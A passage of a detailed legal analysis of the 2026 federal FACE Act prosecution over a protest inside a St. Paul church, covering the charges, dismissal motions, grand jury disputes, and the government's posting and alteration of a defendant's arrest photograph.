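The prosecution's best evidence is the secret plan to enter the church in two groups. Prosecutors can argue that people who only wanted to denounce Easterwood could have stood outside with signs. Instead, the organisers arranged for strangers to stand up among the worshippers as others came through the door, shouting and blowing whistles.

On this theory, the surprise of the protest and the protesters' numbers and closeness were threatening even without an explicit threat of violence, and the congregants' fear of a mass shooting was a predictable result. Prosecutors also allege that when Lemon asked where the pastor was, Levy Armstrong pointed to the front of the church and said he "might have run away". If she said this, it suggests that she knew people might be frightened, though she could also have meant that he was avoiding questions.

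The allegation about the stairs helps prosecutors most on obstruction. They wrote that protesters made it "difficult and hazardous" for parents to fetch their children, which closely follows the wording of the FACE Act. The Act's definition of obstruction concerns passage to or from the building, and the stairs were inside it. But a jury could reasonably conclude that blocking the stairs kept parents from leaving, because they would not leave without their children.

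Few of the obstruction allegations name Levy Armstrong individually. According to the January indictment, Fort interviewed her while the two stood in front of a minivan full of children that was about to leave the church. Prosecutors did not say how long they stood there or whether the driver had to wait. They accused Lemon more directly, alleging that he stood at the main door and blocked departing congregants so he could confront them with "facts" about immigration policy.

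Prosecutors also charged the defendants with aiding and abetting one another, so a jury could convict Levy Armstrong even if she blocked no one herself, as long as she intentionally helped someone who did. Organising the protest would not be enough unless she also intended the obstruction.

"Journalists are not above the law," prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Consolidated Opposition to Defense Motions for Disclosure of Grand Jury Transcripts*, which accused Lemon, Fort and a third defendant, Shane Bollman, of a role in "attacking a church". A press card would not protect a reporter who blocked a doorway, but many of the acts attributed to Lemon, such as interviewing people and livestreaming, are harder to treat as part of the attack.

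### The defence: disruption without force

In the joint motion, the defence lawyers mainly argued that prosecutors had described a disruption and called it a federal crime. They wrote that the facts alleged in the 19-page indictment, even if true, include no physical force, no threat of violence and no obstruction as the FACE Act defines it. They compared this to charging someone with threatening a person on a Minneapolis pavement when the only fact alleged is that the defendant said "hello".

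On threats, the lawyers relied on *Virginia v. Black*, a 2003 Supreme Court ruling that limits criminal threats to statements meant to express a serious intent to commit unlawful violence. Congregants' fear is therefore not enough without evidence of what the protesters meant to communicate. They also cited *United States v. Dinwiddie*, a 1996 ruling by the appeals court that covers Minnesota, on what counts as a threat under the FACE Act.

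*Dinwiddie* also gives prosecutors some support. The defendant had used a bullhorn to remind a doctor at a clinic about a murdered colleague, and the court found that her words were threats in context, although she never said outright that she would hurt him. But she had repeatedly warned one man, whereas the closest equivalent at Cities Church is the disputed sentence about judgment, which the pastor recognised as scripture.

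The defence is less convincing on what counts as obstruction. In their introduction, the lawyers wrote that the law requires protesters to have "fully blocked" the way in or out, but it also covers making passage unreasonably difficult or hazardous, as they acknowledged later in the motion. Their more persuasive arguments are that having to step around people in an aisle is a minor inconvenience and that prosecutors often failed to specify which defendant stood where. For example, prosecutors accused the defendants of "collectively" occupying the aisle and chairs, but said only that "some" of them chanted and yelled.

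The lawyers went through the 41 overt acts individually and argued that none of them furthered an illegal aim. An overt act can be legal, such as driving to a meeting place, as long as it serves a criminal plan, so this argument matters less than whether the plan itself was criminal. The most incriminating detail of the alleged plan is the remark about clogging the alleyway, because a blocked alley could make it hard to reach or leave a church. The lawyers accepted that this allegation implies an agreement between the two people who scouted the area, but not that anyone else had joined it.

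The defence also argued that the conspiracy count defined the right at stake too broadly. Prosecutors described it as religious freedom at a place of worship, "as secured by" the FACE Act. The defence said the Act could create, at most, a right to worship without force, threats or physical obstruction, and that prosecutors had left out those limits. The lawyers cited *United States v. Oropesa*, in which another appeals court described the FACE Act's protection for clinics as a right to be free from actual and threatened force. That wording supports the defence's narrower definition, but the ruling also supports the prosecutors' assumption that a conspiracy charge can be based on a right created by the FACE Act.

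If Provinzino adopts the narrow definition, prosecutors will need evidence that the plan involved force, threats or obstruction to prove the conspiracy charge, and evidence that any of these occurred at the church to prove the FACE Act charge. Levy Armstrong's announcement that she would "disrupt business as usual" would then be much less useful to them. The defence has the better reading of the statute, because Congress defined interference as restricting people's movement, not as interrupting their activities.

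Prosecutors have a procedural advantage, however, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss does not weigh evidence. An indictment that repeats the words of the statute is often sufficient, and the FACE Act count does so. In May, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Disclose Grand Jury Proceedings* called similar arguments "a premature effort to litigate the merits". The defence replied in June that waiting would mean several jury trials for 38 people over conduct that is not a crime.

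Singh (2026), in *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*, reported that Judge Katharine Hayden in New Jersey had dismissed a civil FACE Act suit over a pro-Palestinian protest against an event at a synagogue. The Justice Department had accused demonstrators of assaulting worshippers and disrupting the event with plastic trumpets. Hayden found that the department had not adequately pleaded violations of the law, but gave it 30 days to file an amended complaint. Her decision does not bind Provinzino, and it concerned a civil complaint, not an indictment. The ruling is relevant mainly because courts have had few chances to interpret the law's worship provision, and Dhillon had said the New Jersey suit appeared to be the first to use it.

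### The grand jury transcripts

The defence also wanted to know what prosecutors had told the grand jurors. In the *Joint Petition to Disclose Grand Jury Material*, filed in April, lawyers for most of the defendants wrote that the district's chief judge had noted many irregularities in the case. They suspected that prosecutors had explained the law wrongly, had not asked the grand jurors to consider each defendant separately, and had rushed them by claiming a "national emergency". Lemon, Fort and two others made similar requests.

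Micko denied the requests on 10 June. A defendant who wants the secret records must show a "particularized need" for them, which requires more than a hope of finding a mistake. Micko gave three reasons why the defendants had not done so:

- They had pointed to public misstatements of the law by President Trump and senior Justice Department officials, but had not shown that the prosecutors in the grand jury room said anything improper.
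- Prosecutors in this part of the country have no duty to instruct grand jurors on the law, so a wrong instruction is not a reason to dismiss an indictment that is valid on its face.
- Prosecutors do not have to show grand jurors evidence that favours the defence.

The defendants had compared their case to that of the former FBI director James Comey, in which a judge found that events before the grand jury might be grounds for dismissal. Micko answered that the judge in that case had made specific findings of irregularities, and that he had none before him. He denied the requests "without prejudice", which allowed the defendants to make them again.

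Micko also declined to order the immediate release of evidence that might help Lemon, Fort and the two others. Standing orders already required prosecutors to disclose such evidence to every defendant, and the deadline for the government's wider disclosures had passed on 22 May. He found that the defendants had not shown enough to see the grand jury records, but he did not find that prosecutors had behaved properly before the grand jury.

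Two weeks later, the defendants appealed to Provinzino. Their *Joint Objection to Magistrate Judge's Order Denying Access to Grand Jury Material* argued that Micko had missed their main point, which was that prosecutors had actively misled the grand jurors, not merely failed to instruct them. The distinction is fair, since a lawyer may have no duty to explain the law but can still do harm by explaining it wrongly. But Micko had also cited a ruling that rejected a challenge based on a mistaken instruction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Consolidated Response to Defendants' Objections to the June 10, 2026 Order* argued that Micko's decision was neither clearly wrong nor contrary to law, and that Lemon and Fort were raising issues they had not presented to him.

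On 18 August, Provinzino gave prosecutors a week to produce, for her own review, transcripts and recordings of both grand jury presentations, including any legal instructions and the answers to grand jurors' questions (*Order for In Camera Review*, 2026). She wrote that she needed them to rule on the objections, so the order was not a finding of misconduct. By 10 November, Levy Armstrong's lawyers had at least the testimony of the pastor, Jonathan Parnell, which they quoted in the dispute over 1 Peter 4. Provinzino may have released it, or prosecutors may have handed it over as the statement of a likely trial witness.

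### The motions and the November hearings

By the autumn, the defendants had filed more than five dozen motions. NACDL's docket list gives these dates for the main attempts to end the case:

| Ground for dismissal | Defence motions | Prosecutors' opposition |
|---|---|---|
| The alleged facts are not a crime | 24 June, 6 and 7 August | 16 October |
| First Amendment | 6, 7 and 31 August | 16 October |
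| Vindictive or selective prosecution | 6, 7 and 31 August | 16 October |
| Congress's power over commerce | 31 August | 15 October |
| Outrageous government misconduct | 31 August | 12 October |
| Illegal use of summonses | 31 August | 18 September |

In the First Amendment motion, according to an article in The Daily Signal, the defendants described their conduct as "pure speech and assembly" and wrote that the Constitution makes no exception to free speech in churches. Tyler O'Neil, who wrote the article, objected that the government had charged them with violating churchgoers' religious freedom, not with speaking.

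O'Neil is right that free speech does not include a right to take over someone else's service. The defendants in the Mall of America case lost a similar argument about private property in 2015. But the lack of a right to protest inside a church does not make the protest a federal felony. State or city prosecutors normally handle trespass, and the St. Paul city attorney decided not to bring charges. Congress also specified that the FACE Act does not prohibit peaceful demonstrations protected by the First Amendment.

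In the joint motion, the defence lawyers cited *Snyder v. Phelps*, in which the Supreme Court protected a church group's deeply offensive picketing on public land about 1,000 feet from a soldier's funeral in Maryland. The case supports the defence on offensive words, such as Kelly's alleged remarks about Nazis, but not on entering the building.

The argument about commerce is narrower. Congress can pass laws only under powers the Constitution grants, including the power to regulate trade between states. A clinic sells medical services, so its connection to commerce is fairly clear. A Sunday service is harder to fit under that power, so the challenge is stronger against the worship provision than against the rest of the FACE Act.

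To win on vindictive prosecution, the defendants must show that the government charged them to punish them for exercising their rights. Selective prosecution requires evidence that the government, for improper reasons, did not charge comparable people. Such motions rarely succeed because courts generally presume that prosecutors act properly. Lemon filed his own motion, *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*, and ABC News reported on it the same day in *'Vindictive motivations'* (2026).

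The defendants have more to support their motions to dismiss than most. Vice President Vance promised prison for the protesters before any trial, officials in Washington took a leading role, and prosecutors continued after Micko refused five warrants. Levy Armstrong has also cited the use of her arrest pictures as a sign of bad faith. The department's record on the FACE Act is also relevant. Singh reported that under Trump it had cut back the law's use in abortion cases, saying earlier prosecutions were political, and that Trump had pardoned several people convicted under it. Dhillon said those limits did not apply to houses of worship.

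Prosecutors have a plausible innocent explanation. The protesters ended a Sunday service on camera, and an administration that had made religious freedom a priority might have prosecuted them whatever their politics. The best test would be how prosecutors responded to a comparable disruption of a church by the administration's supporters. Without such a case, the different treatment of abortion clinics and churches suggests a policy preference but does not prove that the government was punishing these defendants for their views on ICE.

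Provinzino's court scheduled four hearings on the motions, starting on Tuesday 3 November. Defendants and their supporters packed the St. Paul courthouse that week, MPR News reported. At a news conference after the first hearing, Levy Armstrong called the charges "a clear targeted attack" and said the prosecution's case had "so many gaping holes". The government had earlier accused the defendants of trying to "micromanage" its prosecution. It also opposed their request for a bill of particulars, which would specify what each of them allegedly did.

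The last two hearings were scheduled for 9 and 10 November. On the 9th, Hoggard (2026) reported in *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest* that the two journalists and dozens of other defendants were asking the court to dismiss the case. As of early December 2026, neither a ruling on the motions nor a trial date had been publicly reported.

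## The dispute over publishing the pictures

Critics object to both pictures. The Noem photograph appears to be accurate, so the dispute over it concerns Levy Armstrong's privacy, her right to a fair trial and the government's use of arrests as publicity. The White House copy raises the same concerns, but it was also falsified to show her in tears, which even a person who approves of publishing arrest photographs could object to.

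### Whom the publicity rules bind

Under the Justice Department's policy on publicity about the people it prosecutes (28 C.F.R. 50.2), staff should not help news media photograph or film anyone in federal custody. They also should not release photographs of a defendant "unless a law enforcement function is served thereby". The policy makes an exception for fugitives, since publishing their pictures can help catch them, but Levy Armstrong was already in custody when Noem's account posted hers.

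The policy did not apply to Noem. The index in eCFR's *Title 28*, current to July 2026, lists it as covering "personnel of the Department of Justice". DHS is a separate department, and White House staff belong to neither. The Justice Department's publicity rules once covered immigration agents. Its archived policy, *Media Relations*, lists the former Immigration and Naturalization Service alongside the FBI. Those agents left the Justice Department in 2003, when the new DHS took over immigration enforcement.

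The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so if the agent who filmed the arrest worked for the FBI, as Levy Armstrong said, the policy applied to him and to any colleague who passed the picture on. Sharing a photograph with another agency for an investigation would be routine, but sharing it so that a cabinet secretary could post it would be hard to justify under the policy, unless publicity itself counts as a law enforcement function. If the agent worked for HSI, the policy did not cover him. The policy also gives a defendant little help, because it consists of "generally applicable guidelines" about what staff "should" do.

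Courts can also restrict what people involved in a case say about it in public. According to an old copy of *LR 83.2 Free Press*, a former rule of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, "a lawyer or law firm" had a duty not to release information that was reasonably likely to interfere with a fair trial. The court abolished the rule in 2017 because it conflicted with the state's professional conduct rules for lawyers, which the court had also adopted. The court's *Local Rules* (2024) require every attorney who practises there to follow those state rules, and allow a judge to punish violations with anything from a private admonition to disbarment.

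These rules probably covered Attorney General Bondi, a lawyer whose name is on the indictment, but they did not cover Noem, who is not a lawyer. Under the American Bar Association's model rule, prosecutors must also take reasonable care to stop investigators on a case from making statements that the prosecutors could not make themselves. That might have required prosecutors to warn the HSI agents against publicising the arrest. But a prosecutor in Minneapolis has no control over the secretary of homeland security or the president's communications staff.

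Some federal courts have broader rules. In October 2025, Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Tennessee held that a local rule already barred Justice Department and DHS employees from making prejudicial statements about Kilmar Abrego Garcia. The government had wrongly deported Abrego Garcia to El Salvador and later charged him with human smuggling. Crenshaw warned that he could punish future violations, but he refused to issue a gag order. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that silencing members of the executive branch "would be an extraordinary step". Under a rule like Tennessee's, Noem's reference to "Church Riots" might have drawn a similar warning. Minnesota had abolished its nearest equivalent, which had applied only to lawyers.

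### Staged walks before cameras

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, applies to officers from every department. The leading case on arrests as publicity is *Lauro v. Charles*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2000. Police had arrested John Lauro, a Manhattan doorman suspected of stealing from a tenant. A detective later handcuffed Lauro, took him out of the police station, drove him around the block and walked him back inside for a television crew. The court held that this staged walk was unconstitutional because it made the arrest more humiliating and served no law enforcement purpose. It did not rule that every walk past cameras is unconstitutional, and the detective was not held liable because the law had not been clear at the time.

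Three years later, the same court limited that ruling in *Caldarola v. County of Westchester*. The county had filmed the arrests of correction officers accused of disability fraud and given the footage to the press. The arresting officers would have had to walk the suspects to the cars even if no one had been filming. The court decided that the benefits of informing the public about law enforcement and possibly deterring similar crimes outweighed the intrusion on the suspects' privacy. Neither ruling binds judges in Minnesota, which is in a different appeals circuit.

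Levy Armstrong's arrest looks more like the Westchester case. Agents had to get her from the hotel to a vehicle, and no description of the hotel video mentions a detour or a walk repeated for the camera. The agent's assurance that the recording would not be on Twitter makes the publication look worse, but it did not change how agents walked her out.

Levy Armstrong would have a better argument if she could show that the hotel arrest itself was unnecessary. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, says the US attorney first agreed she could surrender at the courthouse. If officials then insisted on an arrest to get pictures, the whole arrest would resemble Lauro's trip around the block. The government could still answer that it had a warrant and that officers need not accept an offer to surrender.

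### Minnesota judges and Bondi's arrest posts

Judges in the same federal court have dealt with similar posts by Bondi. On 28 January, six days after Noem's post, Bondi announced on X that agents had arrested "16 Minnesota rioters" for allegedly assaulting federal officers. One of the accused, Joshua Doyle, said she had also posted a photograph of him in the style of a police booking photo. Doyle asked the court to order Bondi to delete both posts and to stop the government from making further statements about him.

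Magistrate Judge Elsa Bullard refused in May. Her ruling, which Volokh (2026), in *Court Refuses to Order Pam Bondi to Delete Tweeted Booking Photos*, reproduced at length, addressed three arguments:

- Privacy. Doyle relied on a 2016 appeals court decision that defendants have a real privacy interest in their booking photos. Bullard agreed that he had some such interest, but she found that it was not enough by itself to justify a gag order.
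- A fair trial. Doyle said the posts would bias potential jurors. Bullard answered that two posts were far less intensive than the publicity in an earlier case where the Supreme Court had upheld a conviction, and that careful jury selection could deal with any prejudice.
- Bondi's role as a lawyer. Courts can restrict lawyers' comments on their own cases more easily than other people's speech. Bullard found that Doyle had not met even this easier test. She also noted that neither side had discussed the effect of Bondi's departure as attorney general.

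The 2016 decision is awkward for the government because the Justice Department had refused a newspaper's Freedom of Information Act request for booking photos, arguing that releasing them would invade the defendants' privacy. *Judges question Pam Bondi’s social media posts on Minnesota arrests* (2026) also reported that the federal government had traditionally resisted releasing such photos. The Noem photograph comes from the arrest, not from booking, but the privacy interest is similar because both kinds of picture show a person in custody before any court has judged the case.

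Other magistrate judges were harsher. In the case of Nitzana Flores, whom prosecutors accused of attacking Border Patrol agents, Magistrate Judge Foster wrote that the government had exposed Flores to a risk of doxxing and "thumbed its nose at the notion that defendants are innocent until proven guilty", according to Raw Story's *Pam Bondi under fire from judges over 'eyebrow-raising' social media posts*. Foster found that the post had directly violated an order sealing the case. In a separate case, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told prosecutors to address whether pictures Bondi had posted broke a sealing order. *USA v. Ahmed Order June 12 2026* (2026) describes a third instance, in which the court had sealed the complaint at the government's own request eight days before Bondi's announcement.

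Bondi seems to have taken notice. In January, she and Noem publicised Levy Armstrong's arrest while the supporting affidavit was still under seal. In February, when prosecutors charged 30 more people over the church protest, she waited for the court to unseal the indictment and posted less than a minute later. However, none of these judges was ruling on the church case, and a seal on an affidavit does not necessarily stop officials from announcing an arrest.

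The rulings suggest that a court would have been sympathetic to Levy Armstrong but unlikely to order Noem to delete the photograph. Unlike Levy Armstrong, Doyle could argue that the person who posted his picture was a lawyer on his case.

### Should Noem have posted the photograph?

Noem had a reasonable case for announcing the arrest. Arrests use public power, and people are safer when governments acknowledge whom they have detained. Levy Armstrong was a well-known lawyer who had led a protest on a livestream, so her arrest would have been news even without Noem's post. The picture also showed her on her feet, composed and apparently unhurt, which gave the public some information about how the agents treated her.

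Noem's posting of the photograph had another benefit that she presumably did not intend. EFF pointed out that people might never have learned what the arrest really looked like if the government had released only the White House copy. The hotel video would still have shown Levy Armstrong composed, but it would have been harder to prove that someone had altered the White House copy.

Deterrence is a more difficult justification. A picture of a protest leader in custody may discourage people from disrupting church services, and Bondi wanted potential offenders to take notice, writing in February, "We will find you, arrest you, and prosecute you." But the same picture could discourage lawful protests against ICE, and it imposes a kind of public punishment before a trial has established any wrongdoing. In Levy Armstrong's Mall of America case, Judge Cahill objected when a city tried to deter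 future protests by prosecuting the leaders of one. He was criticising charges rather than photographs, but the concern about making an example of someone is much the same.

DHS could have informed the public with the caption alone. Somebody hid the officer's face in the picture but left Levy Armstrong's visible, although she had gone to the hotel because of threats. She was already a public figure and the officer was not, but whoever prepared the picture had evidently thought about the risks of showing a face.

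Noem's caption probably harmed the presumption of innocence more than the photograph did. A picture of someone in custody shows only that police have arrested them, but Noem treated the accusation as fact in her caption.

### "The memes will continue"

When people objected to the altered picture, the White House did not apologise or offer a correction. In a post on X, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, accused the critics of automatically siding with people who had committed "heinous crimes". He promised that law enforcement would go on and that "the memes will continue". Press staff then used the post to answer reporters from outlets including The Minnesota Star Tribune and The Intercept. Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary, shared a post mocking the criticism.

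A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that reporters should cover crimes by immigrants and "the individuals who stormed a place of worship" instead of defending criminals. Neither the spokesperson nor Dorr explained why tears were added to the picture. Both treated Levy Armstrong's guilt as settled, although she had only just appeared before a judge.

The closest thing to a defence of the picture is that it was a meme. The White House had often posted cartoons and obviously artificial pictures, and nobody expects a cartoon of the president to be accurate. Hany Farid, the image forensics expert who compared the two versions of the arrest picture, argued that this one differed from an obvious meme. The White House copy looked like a photograph of a real event from that morning, the large caption presented it as news of an arrest, and nothing in the post indicated that it was a joke.

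David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said that calling the picture a "meme" seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as humour, like the earlier cartoons, and so to protect the White House from criticism for manipulating media (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, Associated Press). He found the purpose of this picture "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons.

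Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, was more favourable and generally praised the White House's social media team. He told Huamani that people who spend a lot of time online would "instantly recognize it as a meme". Older relatives might not understand it, he said, but because it looked real they would ask their children or grandchildren about it, and a fierce reaction would help it spread. This may explain why the post succeeded, but Henry concedes much of Farid's point, because he expected some viewers to think the picture was real, and not all of them will have younger relatives to ask.

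Others worried about the effect on trust in government. Michael Spikes, who teaches news media literacy at Northwestern University, said the public should be able to rely on government information because the government has a responsibility to be accurate. Ramesh Srinivasan, a UCLA professor, feared that the White House was giving other powerful people permission to share unlabelled artificial pictures. A single picture cannot confirm these predictions about long-term effects. More immediately, people now have a reason to doubt the next arrest photograph the White House posts, even if it is genuine.

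The National Press Photographers Association said in a statement quoted by EFF that altering pictures in ways that misrepresent people or events is "incompatible with professional practice". The White House is not a news organisation and never agreed to the profession's standards, but it published what looked like a news photograph when it had access to an accurate one.

### Race, humiliation and her own response

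Gloria Browne-Marshall, a constitutional law professor at John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York, linked the altered picture to racist imagery. EFF similarly compared it with wartime cartoons of Japanese people and with *Time* magazine's 1994 cover, which artificially darkened a photograph of O.J. Simpson. EFF concluded that the only reason to darken an arrested person's skin would be to reinforce racial stereotypes.

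That conclusion goes too far, since any darkening may have been accidental. The rest of the criticism depends less on the editor's intention. The White House took a picture of a Black civil rights lawyer visibly keeping her composure and replaced it with one that showed her in tears. The tears cannot have been accidental, and they made her look humiliated, undermining the dignity she had asked the agents to respect.

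Levy Armstrong's most effective response was to release the hotel video, which let people judge for themselves. Kushner had already called the altered picture "outrageous defamation" on the day of the arrest, and accused the administration of racism and of being willing to "literally invent reality". In a later court filing, her lawyers said the White House had made it "falsely appear that she was crying" and darkened her face.

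### Suing over the altered picture

No general federal law prohibits publishing a fake picture of someone without consent. As NOTUS noted, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, covers intimate images, including artificial ones. Levy Armstrong would therefore need to rely on older kinds of legal claim.

Defamation is the obvious claim for Levy Armstrong to bring, and the White House's admission that somebody altered the picture would help her prove it was false. She would still have to show that a picture of her crying damaged her reputation. A greater obstacle is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many wrongs by its employees but excludes libel and slander. If an official posted the picture as part of the job, the government can usually take that official's place as defendant, and the exclusion then defeats the claim.

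A constitutional claim would be difficult too. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Kentucky had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a photograph of Edward Davis, who had been arrested but not convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate his right to due process. The case is fairly similar to Levy Armstrong's because a false label on a real photograph damaged Davis's reputation, and the altered picture of her real arrest showed false tears.

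### The pictures in the criminal case

Lawyers disagreed from the start about whether the altered picture would affect the prosecution. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer who has worked on prominent federal cases, told The Intercept that the picture made Levy Armstrong look "weak and scared", which some people might take as a sign of guilt. "I'd try to use it as evidence that this was a political prosecution," he said. He thought the picture was more useful as evidence because it came from the White House, which in his view controlled Bondi, who was responsible for the arrest.

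Ron Kuby, a veteran civil rights lawyer, would also have tried to prevent another such post. But he predicted that no judge would dismiss the charges or impose "any meaningful sanction" because of this one. For Kuby, the real outrage was that the government had turned a simple disorderly conduct case into a federal prosecution for propaganda purposes.

Some early commentary was more favourable to the defence. Martucci reported in *Experts*, a story for the Minnesota Reformer, that the White House post might have damaged the government's case. Pete Johnson, a Minneapolis defence lawyer and former prosecutor, told Martucci that defence lawyers can cite prosecutors' public comments when they challenge the legitimacy of charges. He also saw serious ethical problems in trying to tarnish a person through the media instead of leaving the matter to a court. The New York Times, in a passage quoted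 by EFF, suggested that Levy Armstrong's lawyers could accuse the administration of making improper extrajudicial statements, meaning prejudicial public comments about a pending case.

That accusation is difficult to establish because the rules restrict prosecutors and the people working with them, and the White House communications office did not prosecute Levy Armstrong. Her lawyers would need evidence that a prosecutor supplied the picture, approved the post or failed to restrain someone under the prosecutor's control. Bullard's ruling in the Doyle case also suggests that a Minnesota judge would rely on jury selection to remove people influenced by the picture. By the time of trial, many potential jurors may remember the picture mainly as a fake, which could hurt the government more than the defendant.

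The picture is more useful as evidence of motive for a vindictive prosecution claim, but her lawyers would still have to connect the hostility behind it to the decision to charge her. Abrego Garcia made that connection in May 2026, when Judge Crenshaw dismissed the smuggling indictment against him. According to The Standing's *Judge dismisses DOJ human-smuggling case against Abrego Garcia as vindictive prosecution* (2026), Crenshaw found that the government would not have brought the case if Abrego Garcia had not successfully challenged his deportation in court. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* opens with a 1940 warning by Attorney General Robert Jackson that prosecutors might pick a person and then look for a crime. "That is the situation here," Crenshaw wrote. The Justice Department said it would appeal.

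Abrego Garcia could point out that prosecutors charged him after he won in court. The timing is less helpful to Levy Armstrong, because prosecutors had prepared the complaint by 20 January, two days before the White House posted the picture. The post can therefore only suggest what officials already thought. Prosecutors can also say that they charged her because of what happened in the church. A federal judge in New Jersey rejected a vindictive prosecution claim by the congresswoman LaMonica McIver, which shows that political hostility does not guarantee that such a claim will succeed.

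Comments that officials made before or during the charging decision are better evidence. *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* collects several. On 20 January, while the government was seeking arrest warrants, Trump called Lemon a "loser" and the protesters "agitators" and "professional paid people". The motion also cites a White House post from after Lemon's arrest, with his picture and the words "When life gives you lemons". Lemon's lawyers presented that post as part of a much longer history of attacks on him. If the judge would not dismiss the case, they asked for access to evidence about the government's motives. Levy Armstrong's picture could be useful for the same purpose, since internal messages about it might show who wanted it and whether prosecutors were involved.

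Levy Armstrong's lawyers cited the pictures in a motion to loosen her release conditions. According to Raw Story, they described both Noem's photograph and the White House's altered copy, and accused the government of "nakedly obvious bad faith". They also pointed to her 23 years in Minnesota, her husband and children there, and the two businesses she ran.

No judge is known to have ruled on what the altered picture implies about the prosecution. *Cities Church Protest* (Combs, 2026) reported that defence lawyers argued at the November hearings that the charges were politically motivated, and that prosecutors disagreed. The dismissal motions are undecided, so Kuby's prediction has held so far. Lichtman's advice was also sound, since he said only that he would try to use the picture as evidence, and Levy Armstrong's lawyers did so.

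### Complaints, records and the post itself

It is unclear whether Congress has inquired about the altered picture, whether anyone has filed an ethics complaint or a records request, and whether the White House post is still online. An ethics investigation could be hard to detect because, under the Minnesota court's rules, a judge can appoint a lawyer to investigate another attorney's conduct, but the papers stay sealed unless the court imposes public discipline. Such an investigation could examine the prosecutors' part in the publicity, but the court could not discipline White House staff who do not practise before it.

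A records request would be more likely to succeed at DHS than at the White House. The Freedom of Information Act covers DHS but not the president's immediate staff, whose records generally stay closed to such requests until five years after the president leaves office. DHS could still withhold material about a pending prosecution. Any records it released might include the photograph as it came from the agent's device and any message used to send a copy to the White House.
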